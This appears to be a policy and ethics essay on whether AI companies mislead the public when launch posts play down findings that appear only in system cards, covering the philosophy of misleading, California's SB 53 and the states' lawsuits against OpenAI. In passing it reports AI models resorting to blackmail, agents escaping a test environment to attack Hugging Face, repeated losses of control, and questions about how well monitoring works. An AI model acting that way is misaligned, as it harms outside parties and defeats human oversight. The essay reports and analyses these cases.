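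Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

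Good safeguards may keep a risk low as models improve, but a risk that is low because models are limited will grow. A journalist who reported only that independent experts agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate but would have missed the most important part. Mowshowitz gave a fuller account in just a section heading, writing that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that risk is low.

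Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reader of the published report would have been too optimistic. The defense that experts will read the document fails here because the public version left out some of the bad news.

A second pair of reviews shows the same problem in numbers. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its own research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes what METR found in the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of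 the company's leading indicators. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that the figure was so close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

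Outsiders can't check most of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a serious safety concern as well as a commercial one. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give them the full report but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public therefore has to trust METR much as it would otherwise have to trust Anthropic.

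Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is socially too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the misalignment review, but it didn't use that right or redact anything. METR published criticism that must have been unwelcome to the company, so the close ties have not kept METR quiet, though they could still affect which doubts it pursues.

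Outside review can also improve what a company knows about itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it came across a set the search had missed and found a fourth break-in there. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Readers of a published document could not have discovered the fourth break-in, because Anthropic didn't yet know about it.

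Better access won't help much if the claims are vague. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An evaluator can establish that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs, or that a speedup was 1.97 rather than 1.5, but even with full access can only offer a second opinion on a company's claim that a risk is "low".

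## Is the reader at fault for not reading on?

Even if experts and journalists pass on only some of what a system card contains, people can still read it themselves, so a company can argue that anyone who forms a false belief from reading only the launch post is at least partly to blame. The argument has some force when the reader is a professional buyer who knows that a launch post is a sales document. It is much weaker for ordinary users, and it fails for people who never chose to deal with the company.

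Philosophers have discussed this problem mainly as a question about lying and misleading. In an example from *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul, 2021), someone who falsely says "I'm an expert on statistics" in order to deceive is lying. Someone who truthfully says "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel", hoping the listener will infer expertise, is deliberately misleading. Like the panel remark, most of the disputed sentences in the Fable 5 launch post are true but likely to leave readers with a false belief. Whether anyone at Anthropic hoped for that belief is a separate question.

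### The case against the reader

Joseph Ellin argued that a misled person helps to bring about the deception. He said the victim draws an inference that the evidence doesn't verify and then "fails to ask the speaker to confirm" it (quoted in Lee, *Why Lying is a Greater Wrong than Trickery*). On this view, a misleader is responsible for only part of the false belief, while a liar is responsible for all of it.

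Criminal law sometimes makes a similar distinction. In *Lying, Misleading, and Falsely Denying* (2001), the legal scholar Stuart Green points out that witnesses commit perjury only if they say something literally false. In 1973 the US Supreme Court applied that rule to Samuel Bronston, a film producer. A lawyer had asked Bronston under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had one himself. The court overturned his conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again.

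Some people apply the same rule to bargaining and call it *caveat auditor*, or "let the listener beware". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Negotiating With Liars* says that negotiators commonly try to mislead one another and that nobody should expect full disclosure at a flea market.

An AI company could make a strong case that the reader is at fault. It ran the test, published an embarrassing result and linked to the document from the announcement. Every summary leaves something out, so someone will always infer something false from it, and no speaker can be responsible for every inference that strangers draw. Adults know that product announcements are promotional, and they can click a link. Assuming that they can't look after themselves may even be disrespectful. Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, observes that people want to make certain decisions themselves partly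 because having others decide for them would treat them as less than competent.

Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, offers the best argument that misleading is less serious than lying. People need to rely on one another for information. Once they catch someone lying, they can't trust anything that person tells them, but if they catch someone misleading them, they can still ask a direct question and believe the answer. Webber's example is a British television interview in which Jeremy Paxman put the same yes-or-no question to the politician Michael Howard twelve times, and Howard dodged it every time. Viewers learned that they couldn't trust what he implied, but also that he would rather look evasive than lie.

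If a company's launch posts are slanted but its system cards are accurate, researchers who no longer believe the posts can still rely on the cards. That is a good reason to condemn a false system card more harshly than a slanted launch post, but it doesn't show that people who believed the post were at fault.

### Why drawing the inference isn't a fault

Webber rejects the claim that misled listeners share the blame. Webber argues that conversation works only if people assume that the speaker is trying to be helpful and informative, so listeners are obliged to draw the obvious conclusion. Webber credits this point partly to Jonathan Adler, whose well-known 1997 article defends the moral distinction between lying and misleading. So the distinction doesn't depend on treating the listener's inference as careless. Webber adds that a victim's contribution, such as leaving the door unlocked before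 a burglary, doesn't generally make the wrong less serious.

The perjury rule is a poor guide to launch posts because Bronston faced a trained questioner who could ask a follow-up at once, while someone reading a launch post has nobody to question. Fraud is a closer legal comparison, and Green notes that a person can commit fraud with a statement that is deceptive but literally true.

Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, goes further than Webber and argues that misleading is generally no better than lying, other things being equal. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, reconstructs her argument as follows. If the distinction matters morally, it must be because of a difference in outcome, motive or method. When a liar and a misleader have the same motive and produce the same false belief, they differ only in method, and the choice between a false sentence and a misleading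 true one seems morally trivial. Barber objects that method sometimes does matter, since borrowing a neighbor's bicycle with permission is better than taking it at night, even if the neighbor would never notice. But he agrees with Saul that the difference between lying and misleading is more like the difference between using a gun and using a dagger, which doesn't matter morally.

Clea Rees argues in *Better Lie* that misleading is usually worse than lying, because it abuses the listener's willingness to work out what the speaker means. Sam Berstler defends the traditional view that lying is worse, arguing that liars, unlike misleaders, treat other members of their linguistic community unfairly. Viebahn replies that some lies aren't unfair in this way.

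AI companies would gain little by showing that misleading is less bad than lying. A company that misled people would still need a separate argument that it did nothing wrong, or that its readers were at fault.

Barber's own proposal is more useful to companies. He thinks the important question is what a speaker expresses, openly or by hinting, not what the audience works out independently. Anthropic didn't mention prompt injection in the Fable 5 launch post, so a reader who concluded that the model was hard to hijack while browsing went beyond anything Anthropic had expressed, unless "safe for general use" covers it. But "Users will be informed whenever this occurs" does express a policy of telling users when the company holds the model back.

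### One statement or two?

A company could try to avoid the debate by arguing that the launch post and the system card are a single statement. On that view, the company has told its audience everything, and readers who stop after the first two pages are at fault for missing the rest.

This argument works best for vague words. "Safe for general use" doesn't specify how safe, or against whom. If the post and the card are one statement, perhaps "safe" in the post means safe by the card's standard for hacking, which was to withstand top experts for several days. In that case, the claim is true.

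Against this reasoning, Leth (2022) argues in *Lying and Misleading in Context* that speakers should answer for whatever their listeners were warranted in assuming. Listeners have to fill gaps in almost everything they hear. For example, they take "I have eaten" to mean that the speaker has eaten today. If only the speaker's private intention counted, anyone could escape responsibility by later claiming to have meant something else.

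Leth illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes asks Inspector Lestrade whether he is armed, and Lestrade replies that as long as he has trousers he has a hip pocket, and as long as he has a hip pocket he has something in it. If that something were a beetle, Holmes could fairly complain, even though every word was true. Similarly, readers of a launch post are entitled to interpret "safe" using the rest of the post and their ordinary experience, and they can't apply a standard from a document they haven't seen.

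If two teams wrote the Fable 5 post and card as separate documents, the mismatch over the number of new safeguards may be an innocent mistake. But on the single-statement view, the company contradicted itself, and it can't blame the division of labor while asking readers to treat everything it published as one message. Emphasis also matters within a single statement. A surveyor who spends the first minute praising a house and mentions the cracked foundation three hours later has given the buyer a poor report, even if the buyer stays to the end.

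If the launch post and the card are two separate statements, the company has to defend the post without relying on the card. The company deserves credit for being honest in the card, but the card has a smaller audience and doesn't correct what the company told people who read only the post.

Whether a launch post and its model card are one statement or two depends on how readers encounter them. A price with an asterisk and a note underneath is one statement, because anyone who sees the price also sees that something qualifies it. A launch post could incorporate part of the card in the same way, for instance by calling the model "safe by the standard in section 3". Readers would then know that "safe" had a special meaning, even if they didn't look it up. A general link to the card doesn't show them that, so for most readers the post and the card are two statements.

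### Disclosure and communication

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that publishing information is not the same as communicating it. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she wrote that transparency "certainly destroys secrecy" but may do little to limit deception. O'Neill and Bardrick applied the point to corporations in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017). They wrote that transparency is "only a matter of putting content in the public domain", and that people with little time or knowledge often find that content inaccessible, unintelligible or impossible to assess.

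A typical system card is easy to access, since anyone can download it for free. It does less well on intelligibility, because most findings are hard to interpret without training, and worst on assessment, because even specialists often can't check how a company ran its tests. By these standards, a card that is excellent disclosure for a researcher can still communicate very little to a parent deciding whether a child should use the model.

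The distinction resolves much of the argument about buried findings. A company accused of keeping a result secret can fully answer the charge by showing that the result was in the card. O'Neill accepts in *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* that transparency is an effective antidote to secrecy. But disclosure in the card does not answer the charge that the company's launch post misled people.

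In *Some Limits of Informed Consent*, which is about medicine, O'Neill calls completely specific consent an illusion and recommends letting people control how much information they receive. By that standard, companies don't have to put everything in the first document. *Medicine is Patriarchal, But Alternative Medicine is Not the Answer* quotes a passage calling for "extendable information", meaning easy access to more detail behind a first, second or third layer. A launch post, a short safety overview and a system card fit this description well. But O'Neill also requires that patients not be deceived and that they be able to judge for themselves whether they have been. Layers meet that requirement when the deeper ones add detail, but not when a deeper one reverses the impression left by the first, because people who stopped early had no way of knowing they needed to continue.

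She also warns that people who know everything they write will become public may "massage the truth" or write bland reports. If critics treat every unflattering page in a system card as proof of a cover-up, companies have a reason to write less informative cards.

So far the argument has been about what a company owes each reader. Attas (1999), in *What's wrong with "deceptive" advertising?*, thinks we should look at the effects on society instead, because a deceptive advertisement need not harm the person it deceives. Someone might buy a product for a false reason and be happy with it. Attas also rejects explanations based on harm to competitors or on the consumer's autonomy. He would decide whether the advertiser who misled or the consumer who misunderstood is responsible by considering what would happen to society if the practice were generally permitted. That makes the legal standard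 of the reasonable consumer partly a moral decision about how much care to expect of people, as well as a fact about how they read.

On this approach, it is no defense that one careful developer opened the card and understood it. If every AI company were free to reassure people in the launch post and correct the impression in the card, the public would have to read thousands of pages a year or stop believing announcements. A company with a safer model would suffer too, because nobody would believe its launch post. But the same test also counts against requiring companies to mention every bad result in every announcement, because people would learn to skip the warnings, including the important ones.

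### Three states of mind behind the same sentence

Suppose a company announces a browsing assistant with the sentence "It achieved our best score yet on a leading security test." The sentence is true. On page 97 of the linked card, the company reports that attackers can hijack the assistant while it browses 13 times as often as the previous model. The figures resemble those for Fable 5, but the people and their motives are invented:

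- **Intended:** the communications director has read page 97 and chooses the sentence so that customers will think the assistant is secure while browsing.
- **Foreseen:** the director has read page 97 and expects customers to get the wrong idea, but chooses the sentence because it is the best news available.
- **Overlooked:** the director hasn't read page 97, and nobody compares the post with the card.

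Customers see the same words and form the same belief whether or not the company meant well, so any duty they have to read further is also the same. A company therefore can't show that its readers were careless by showing that it meant well. Its state of mind affects only how much blame it deserves. As O'Neill observes, it is irritating to be misled by an honest mistake but much worse to be someone's dupe.

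If a survey found that customers understood the browsing risk anyway, a director who intended the false belief would have failed, while one who merely expected it would be unharmed or even pleased. Many moral traditions treat this difference as important because people may sometimes cause a foreseen harm for a good enough reason, as a surgeon causes pain. Here the reason would be brevity, which would be a decent excuse if the correction took five pages of statistics. But the director could have fixed the problem by adding "but it is easier to hijack while browsing". Leaving those words out gains so little that merely expecting the false belief is almost as bad as intending it.

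The case where the director overlooked page 97 is the most sympathetic, and it is probably common at companies where separate teams rush to finish two documents on the same day. Saul distinguishes negligent falsehood, a false statement by someone who should have known better, from both lying and deliberate misleading. The sentence about the security test is true, so the director's fault would be negligent misleading. How serious that is depends on how hard it would have been to check, and an employee with an AI model could compare the two documents in minutes. The safety team knew about page 97, so the company can't plead complete ignorance of it, although the director personally may have done little wrong.

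A misleading statement is also no longer an oversight if the company leaves the launch post unchanged after somebody points it out, because the company then foresees that new readers will be misled. Anthropic's uncorrected promise to discuss "each" new safeguard is an example, though probably a harmless one now that users can see when the fourth safeguard acts.

Outsiders can rarely tell which version they are looking at. Leth's standard is helpful because it doesn't require them to. They can ask whether readers' beliefs were warranted, and leave questions of motive to people who can see the company's drafts and emails.

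### Which readers should have checked?

Scanlon imagines someone in a hurry who clicks "Agree" on a long page of terms and later wonders whether they included giving half of all future income to Bill Gates. Such a term wouldn't be morally binding, because nobody should reasonably have understood that clicking the button meant agreeing to it. But it doesn't follow that people are bound only by what they actually read. Scanlon also imagines a gym that writes to its members that it is closing and will give away anything left in the lockers after April 1. A member who reads the letter and then forgets about it can't complain about losing a tennis racket, because the member had a choice under good enough conditions, whether or not they consciously made one.

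The gym put the warning in the letter itself. Suppose it had instead sent a cheerful letter headed "Exciting news about our future", with a link to a 300-page business plan that gave the deadline on page 200. Members would technically still have had the choice, since they could have read the plan. But very few would think the gym was entitled to give away their rackets. According to Scanlon, how much an organization must do depends on the stakes for the people affected and on how much of a burden it would be for others to protect them better, and the gym could have protected its members by adding one sentence to the letter.

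Whether readers are at fault depends partly on how much effort checking takes. It is fair to expect people to read a two-line note beside a claim, but not to expect everyone to search a system card, and companies can predict that most people won't. The effort also adds up. If a million readers each spent five minutes asking an AI model about a launch post, they would spend more than 83,000 hours on something an employee could have fixed in a morning.

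Readers with expertise bear more of the responsibility for not reading on. A security engineer can compare two tables of attack results and see that the new assistant is worse, but most people can't. Scanlon points out that being able to order your own food is worth less if you can't read the menu, and sending most people to the tables likewise gives them little choice.

Higher stakes increase the responsibilities of both the reader and the company. A bank should investigate a model more carefully before letting it handle payments than before letting it draft birthday messages. But the company already knows the result, while readers may not realize how much is at stake until they find the page they were supposed to look for.

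A reader's responsibility also depends on whether they chose to deal with the company. A developer who signs a contract has accepted some responsibility for knowing what the product does, but someone who only saw a headline has not.

Readers are more at fault for not reading on when they have the skill and time to do so and when other people depend on them. These conditions usually occur together. A hospital's software team that installs a browsing assistant without opening the card's section on attacks deserves criticism, because it has the skill, the time and patients who depend on it. A student who uses the free version to plan a trip deserves hardly any. But blaming the hospital doesn't require blaming the company any less. If the company's director intended to mislead buyers, the company is fully to blame for that, even when a buyer was foolish.

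### People who never use the model

The reader-responsibility view has the most trouble with bystanders, such as the possible victims of a biological attack that a model made easier. Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, discusses a case that helps to explain why. Officials have to move hazardous material out of a town, and everyone will be safe who stays indoors that day. They can afford one of two campaigns:

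- A standard warning will reach everyone. One woman, called Curious, will understand it, go to look at the site anyway and permanently damage her lungs.
- A more vivid warning would persuade even Curious to stay at home, but it will miss one man, called Walker, who will go out for his daily stroll and suffer the same injury.

Voorhoeve expects most people to think that protecting Walker is more important than protecting Curious, because she could have avoided her injury and he couldn't. Some philosophers explain this by saying that people who knowingly pass up a safe option forfeit their right to complain. Scanlon and Voorhoeve both reject that explanation, and Voorhoeve thinks it gives too little weight to the need to protect people from their own unwise choices. Even if it were correct, it would apply to a customer who read page 97, understood it and used the browsing assistant anyway,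 whereas a customer who saw only the reassuring post is more like Walker.

AI companies also have an easier decision than Voorhoeve's officials, who had to choose between a warning that reached everyone and one that worked better. With almost no extra effort, a company can publish the full card for specialists and put two plain sentences in the launch post for everyone else.

Bystanders are worse off than Walker, who could have stayed indoors if someone had told him of the danger. They can do very little to protect themselves even if they know about it. O'Neill points out that, in general, nobody can opt out of public harms. Someone who reads all 300 pages of a system card and refuses to use the model would be just as exposed to an engineered disease as someone who had never heard of the model. The usual reason to expect people to read warnings, that reading lets them avoid the harm, doesn't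 apply here.

Bystanders can still use the information collectively, by voting, complaining to their representatives or supporting stricter rules, but this works only if many other people are informed too. If a few careful citizens read the card while most voters and legislators rely on the headline, the careful ones bear the same risk as everybody else. Saying that people who don't read on have only themselves to blame would be especially unfair to these citizens, because they did read on.

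The companies can reasonably reply that a bystander who never saw the launch post wasn't misled by it, and that any danger comes from the model, not from how the company announced it. They can add that regulators and specialists look after the public's interests, and need the detailed card far more than a frank launch post. This reply is largely right that the company didn't deceive most bystanders, but they can still complain if it gave a false impression to people whose decisions affect their safety, including customers, voters and legislators. One launch post probably has little effect on those decisions, but a whole industry's habit of reassuring the public could have much more, and Attas would have us judge the effect of the general practice.

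Anthropic softened its judgment about biological weapons in the Fable 5 launch post. People might reasonably accept a small and uncertain risk of that kind in return for better medicine and cheaper software, but to make that decision they would need to know that the company thought the risk had grown.

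## What do AI laws require beyond publishing the technical document?

Advertising law and securities law mainly protect buyers. Several governments have now passed laws about AI catastrophes, which could also hurt people who never buy anything. California's law requires AI companies to publish what they find about catastrophic risks and separately bans misleading statements about those risks. A company can meet the publishing requirement in a system card, but nothing in the law's text makes the card an excuse for a misleading statement elsewhere. No court appears to have tested that reading yet.

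### Two duties in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have extra duties.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), available in full in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website by the day it releases a new frontier model. Most of the report covers practical details, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. The framework is a separate published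 document that explains how the company will manage catastrophic risks.

Companies were already publishing much of this in system cards, and SB 53 lets them continue. A developer that publishes the information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card" is "deemed in compliance with the applicable paragraph". Otherwise, the report must appear "clearly and conspicuously" on the website. A company can therefore argue that it satisfies the publishing rule even if the required summary is on page 18 of a 300-page card. A stricter court might insist that the card itself be easy to locate, but SB 53 doesn't require the launch post to include the finding.

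The "applicable paragraph" is one of the two lists of what a transparency report must contain. The ban on misleading statements is in another part of the act, which this provision doesn't mention. A frontier developer must not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it is following its own framework. The duties in SB 53 add to those in other laws, so complying with it is no defense to a consumer-law claim either.

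Suppose a company reports on page 150 of its technical document that a new model gave testers expert-level help with a nerve agent. On the same day, an executive announces that the model can't help anyone build a weapon. The company has met its duty to publish, but it has also made a false statement about catastrophic risk, and page 150 is the best evidence that the statement is false.

The ban has an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so the exception doesn't protect a sincere claim that no careful person would have made. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The ban applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, so a smaller company could apparently break the ban without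 risking a fine under SB 53.

Legislators amended the bill to add the good-faith exception and lower the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee.

SB 53 also makes it easier to find out what a company knew. Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years. If an employee who works on the most serious safety risks tells the Attorney General that the company has broken the act, the company can't punish them for it. So a safety researcher can report a launch post that misstates the card's findings on catastrophic risk.

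### Does the ban cover a launch post or an interview?

The publishing rules in SB 53 apply to particular documents, but the ban applies to any "statement", which on a plain reading includes launch posts, interviews and letters to Congress. Companies can speak only through people, so a court would probably treat what Anthropic's head of product management told a reporter on launch day as Anthropic's own statement. It is less clear whether a court would treat an executive's personal opinion the same way.

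The subject of the statement is a bigger obstacle. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
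- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

This definition excludes many of the gaps between Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5 and the model's system card. The verdicts below are judgments about how the text might apply. No regulator appears to have accused Anthropic of breaking the ban with that post.

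| Statement or omission | Is it about catastrophic risk? | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in "over 1,000 hours" | Probably, since the safeguards are meant to stop serious misuse | The strongest case, because the figure was an estimate from tests on another model |
| Fable 5 is "safe for general use" | Probably, for the same reason | A weak case, because the phrase is vague and Anthropic had evidence for it |
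| Misaligned behavior is "low" | Only if it could lead to mass harm | A weak case, because the sentence describes one particular assessment |
| "Users will be informed whenever this occurs" | Probably not | Outside the ban |
| No mention of browser attacks or self-harm | No | Outside the ban |
| "Welcome to the AGI era" (OpenAI) | No | Outside the ban |

SB 53 probably doesn't cover the hidden safeguard, which caused the biggest scandal of the launch. The law's definition of catastrophic risk concerns harm to which the company's own model materially contributes, and the sentence at issue was a promise about customer service. A regulator could still call the safeguard a way of managing catastrophic risk, because Anthropic designed it partly to avoid speeding up less careful developers.

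The state would find even the bug bounty case hard to win, because it would have to show that the difference was material, and Anthropic would invoke the good-faith exception. Anthropic could say that it explained the figure in the card on the same day, which a company trying to deceive people would be unlikely to do. The state could reply that Anthropic's own specialists had already written the correct version, so it was unreasonable to publish a more flattering one. The card can therefore help Anthropic prove good faith while making it harder to prove that the statement was reasonable.

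A company can avoid the ban by not discussing catastrophic risk at all. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that a company's safest choice is probably to say nothing in interviews and posts, and thought this a step in the wrong direction. The good-faith exception makes honest discussion less risky than the reader suggests, and a large developer can't stay silent in its transparency report. Even so, SB 53 makes silence the safest policy in announcements, which many more people read than the report where it requires candor.

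### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

An early accusation under SB 53 concerned OpenAI's promises about its own conduct. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. The system card was more tentative: "We do not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold".

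The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified in the card that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

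OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't rule out such autonomy, especially since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

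In this dispute, OpenAI used a system card to explain a promise it had made in its framework. If the explanation only clarified what the framework already meant, OpenAI may have done nothing wrong. If it materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. A sentence in a system card would be a poor substitute, because people who had read only the framework would still expect the safeguards.

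OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The ban applies to that reply because it is a statement about compliance. If OpenAI sincerely held a reasonable view of an ambiguous text, the exception would protect the reply even if a court later disagreed with that view. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no public ruling on the allegation.

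### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety assurances, but relied on older laws. The case followed a July attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by agents that were running on OpenAI's experimental models and had escaped a test environment. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

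In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state calls these assurances "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public", alleging that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

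According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI objects that the state seems to be singling it out for a problem all the major AI labs have found. The company also says it has published technical reports, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. A report published after an incident is useful, but people who relied on the earlier assurances couldn't have read it first.

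Other officials had already questioned those assurances. In August, several states' attorneys general complained in a letter to OpenAI, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that it had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" test environment was in fact secure and isolated. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, investigators received little more than an outsider could have found.

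The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 didn't cover the incident. SB 53's definitions help explain why. Most of the safety incidents that companies must report under the law involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody is known to have died in the attack on Hugging Face. Developers also don't need to publish a transparency report until they release a model to outsiders, and these models were experimental. For internal use, developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments, which the public can't obtain through a records request.

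Bonta could perhaps still have used the ban on misleading statements, since OpenAI's assurances were about how it controlled dangerous models. But the older laws don't require the state to prove that anyone faced a catastrophe, and they let it ask a court to order changes as well as fines. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to the Digital Compliance Bureau. If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, 400 customers would add up to $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation.

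Florida had sued in June under its own law against deceptive business practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Altman is also a defendant, whereas penalties under SB 53 apply only to companies. These are allegations, and neither state's case tests whether disclosure in a system card can excuse a reassuring launch post. California's case is mainly about a gap between what OpenAI said and what it did, which a disclosure in a system card can't close.

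### Questions the courts haven't answered

SB 53 doesn't define "materially," so courts will have to decide whose opinion determines whether a statement is materially misleading. In consumer law, information is material if it matters to buyers, and in securities law, if it matters to investors. Many of the people SB 53 is meant to protect are neither. If a court considered what matters to an ordinary resident of California, it could find it material that a company called the danger from biological weapons "low" without adding that the danger had grown. If the court considered only customers, it might not find the same omission material.

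It is also unsettled whether a court would read a launch post and its system card together. A company could argue that a statement isn't misleading when a linked document explains it. The state could answer that legislators let companies meet the publishing requirement with a larger document but included no similar allowance in the ban on misleading statements. The state's argument is stronger, but a court could still consider the link when deciding whether the company acted in good faith.

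Nobody has yet established how to count violations when a company repeats a claim in a post, a video and ten interviews, or whether a judgment such as "low" can be false if the company believes it. The first official reports under SB 53 are due on January 1, 2027, but they may not help much with either question because they will cover safety incidents and employees' disclosures without naming the companies involved.

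### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's answers may influence other places. New York's RAISE Act, amended to be close to SB 53, takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the two with a new Illinois law and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York will require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article from The Paypers. Because the laws share a structure, a New York court would probably also treat publishing a finding and describing it honestly as separate duties.

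Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will do more to verify what companies publish. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records might have been able to determine whether OpenAI's tests supported its claim about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. Outside evaluators such as METR have had such access only when companies agreed to it. Audits will probably help less with vague words like "safe".

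The European Union relies more on a regulator to review what companies disclose. Under the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, companies with the most advanced models send a detailed safety report to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary only if, and only as far as, this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive details. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

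This arrangement has a clear advantage over a public system card, because officials can demand more information and companies can tell them things that would be dangerous to publish. Under the AI Act, a company that gives the Commission misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the limit would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. But this rule protects only the regulator from being misled. A company could give the AI Office a full and accurate report and still publish a reassuring launch post, which would mainly fall under Europe's consumer laws. It also couldn't tell the public that "it was all in the report", because the public may never have been able to read it.

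## What would an adequate announcement say?

An adequate launch post has to be consistent with the system card and include the few findings that would change its readers' minds, but it doesn't have to list every bad test result. Anthropic could have met that standard for Claude Fable 5 by adding about 36 words.

The laws on advertising, securities and AI mostly prohibit certain statements. Rules on privacy notices, drug advertisements and contract terms are more useful for deciding what to put first when the full text is too long for most people to read. None of these rules governs AI launches, but a company could adopt a principle from each.

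### Privacy notices in layers

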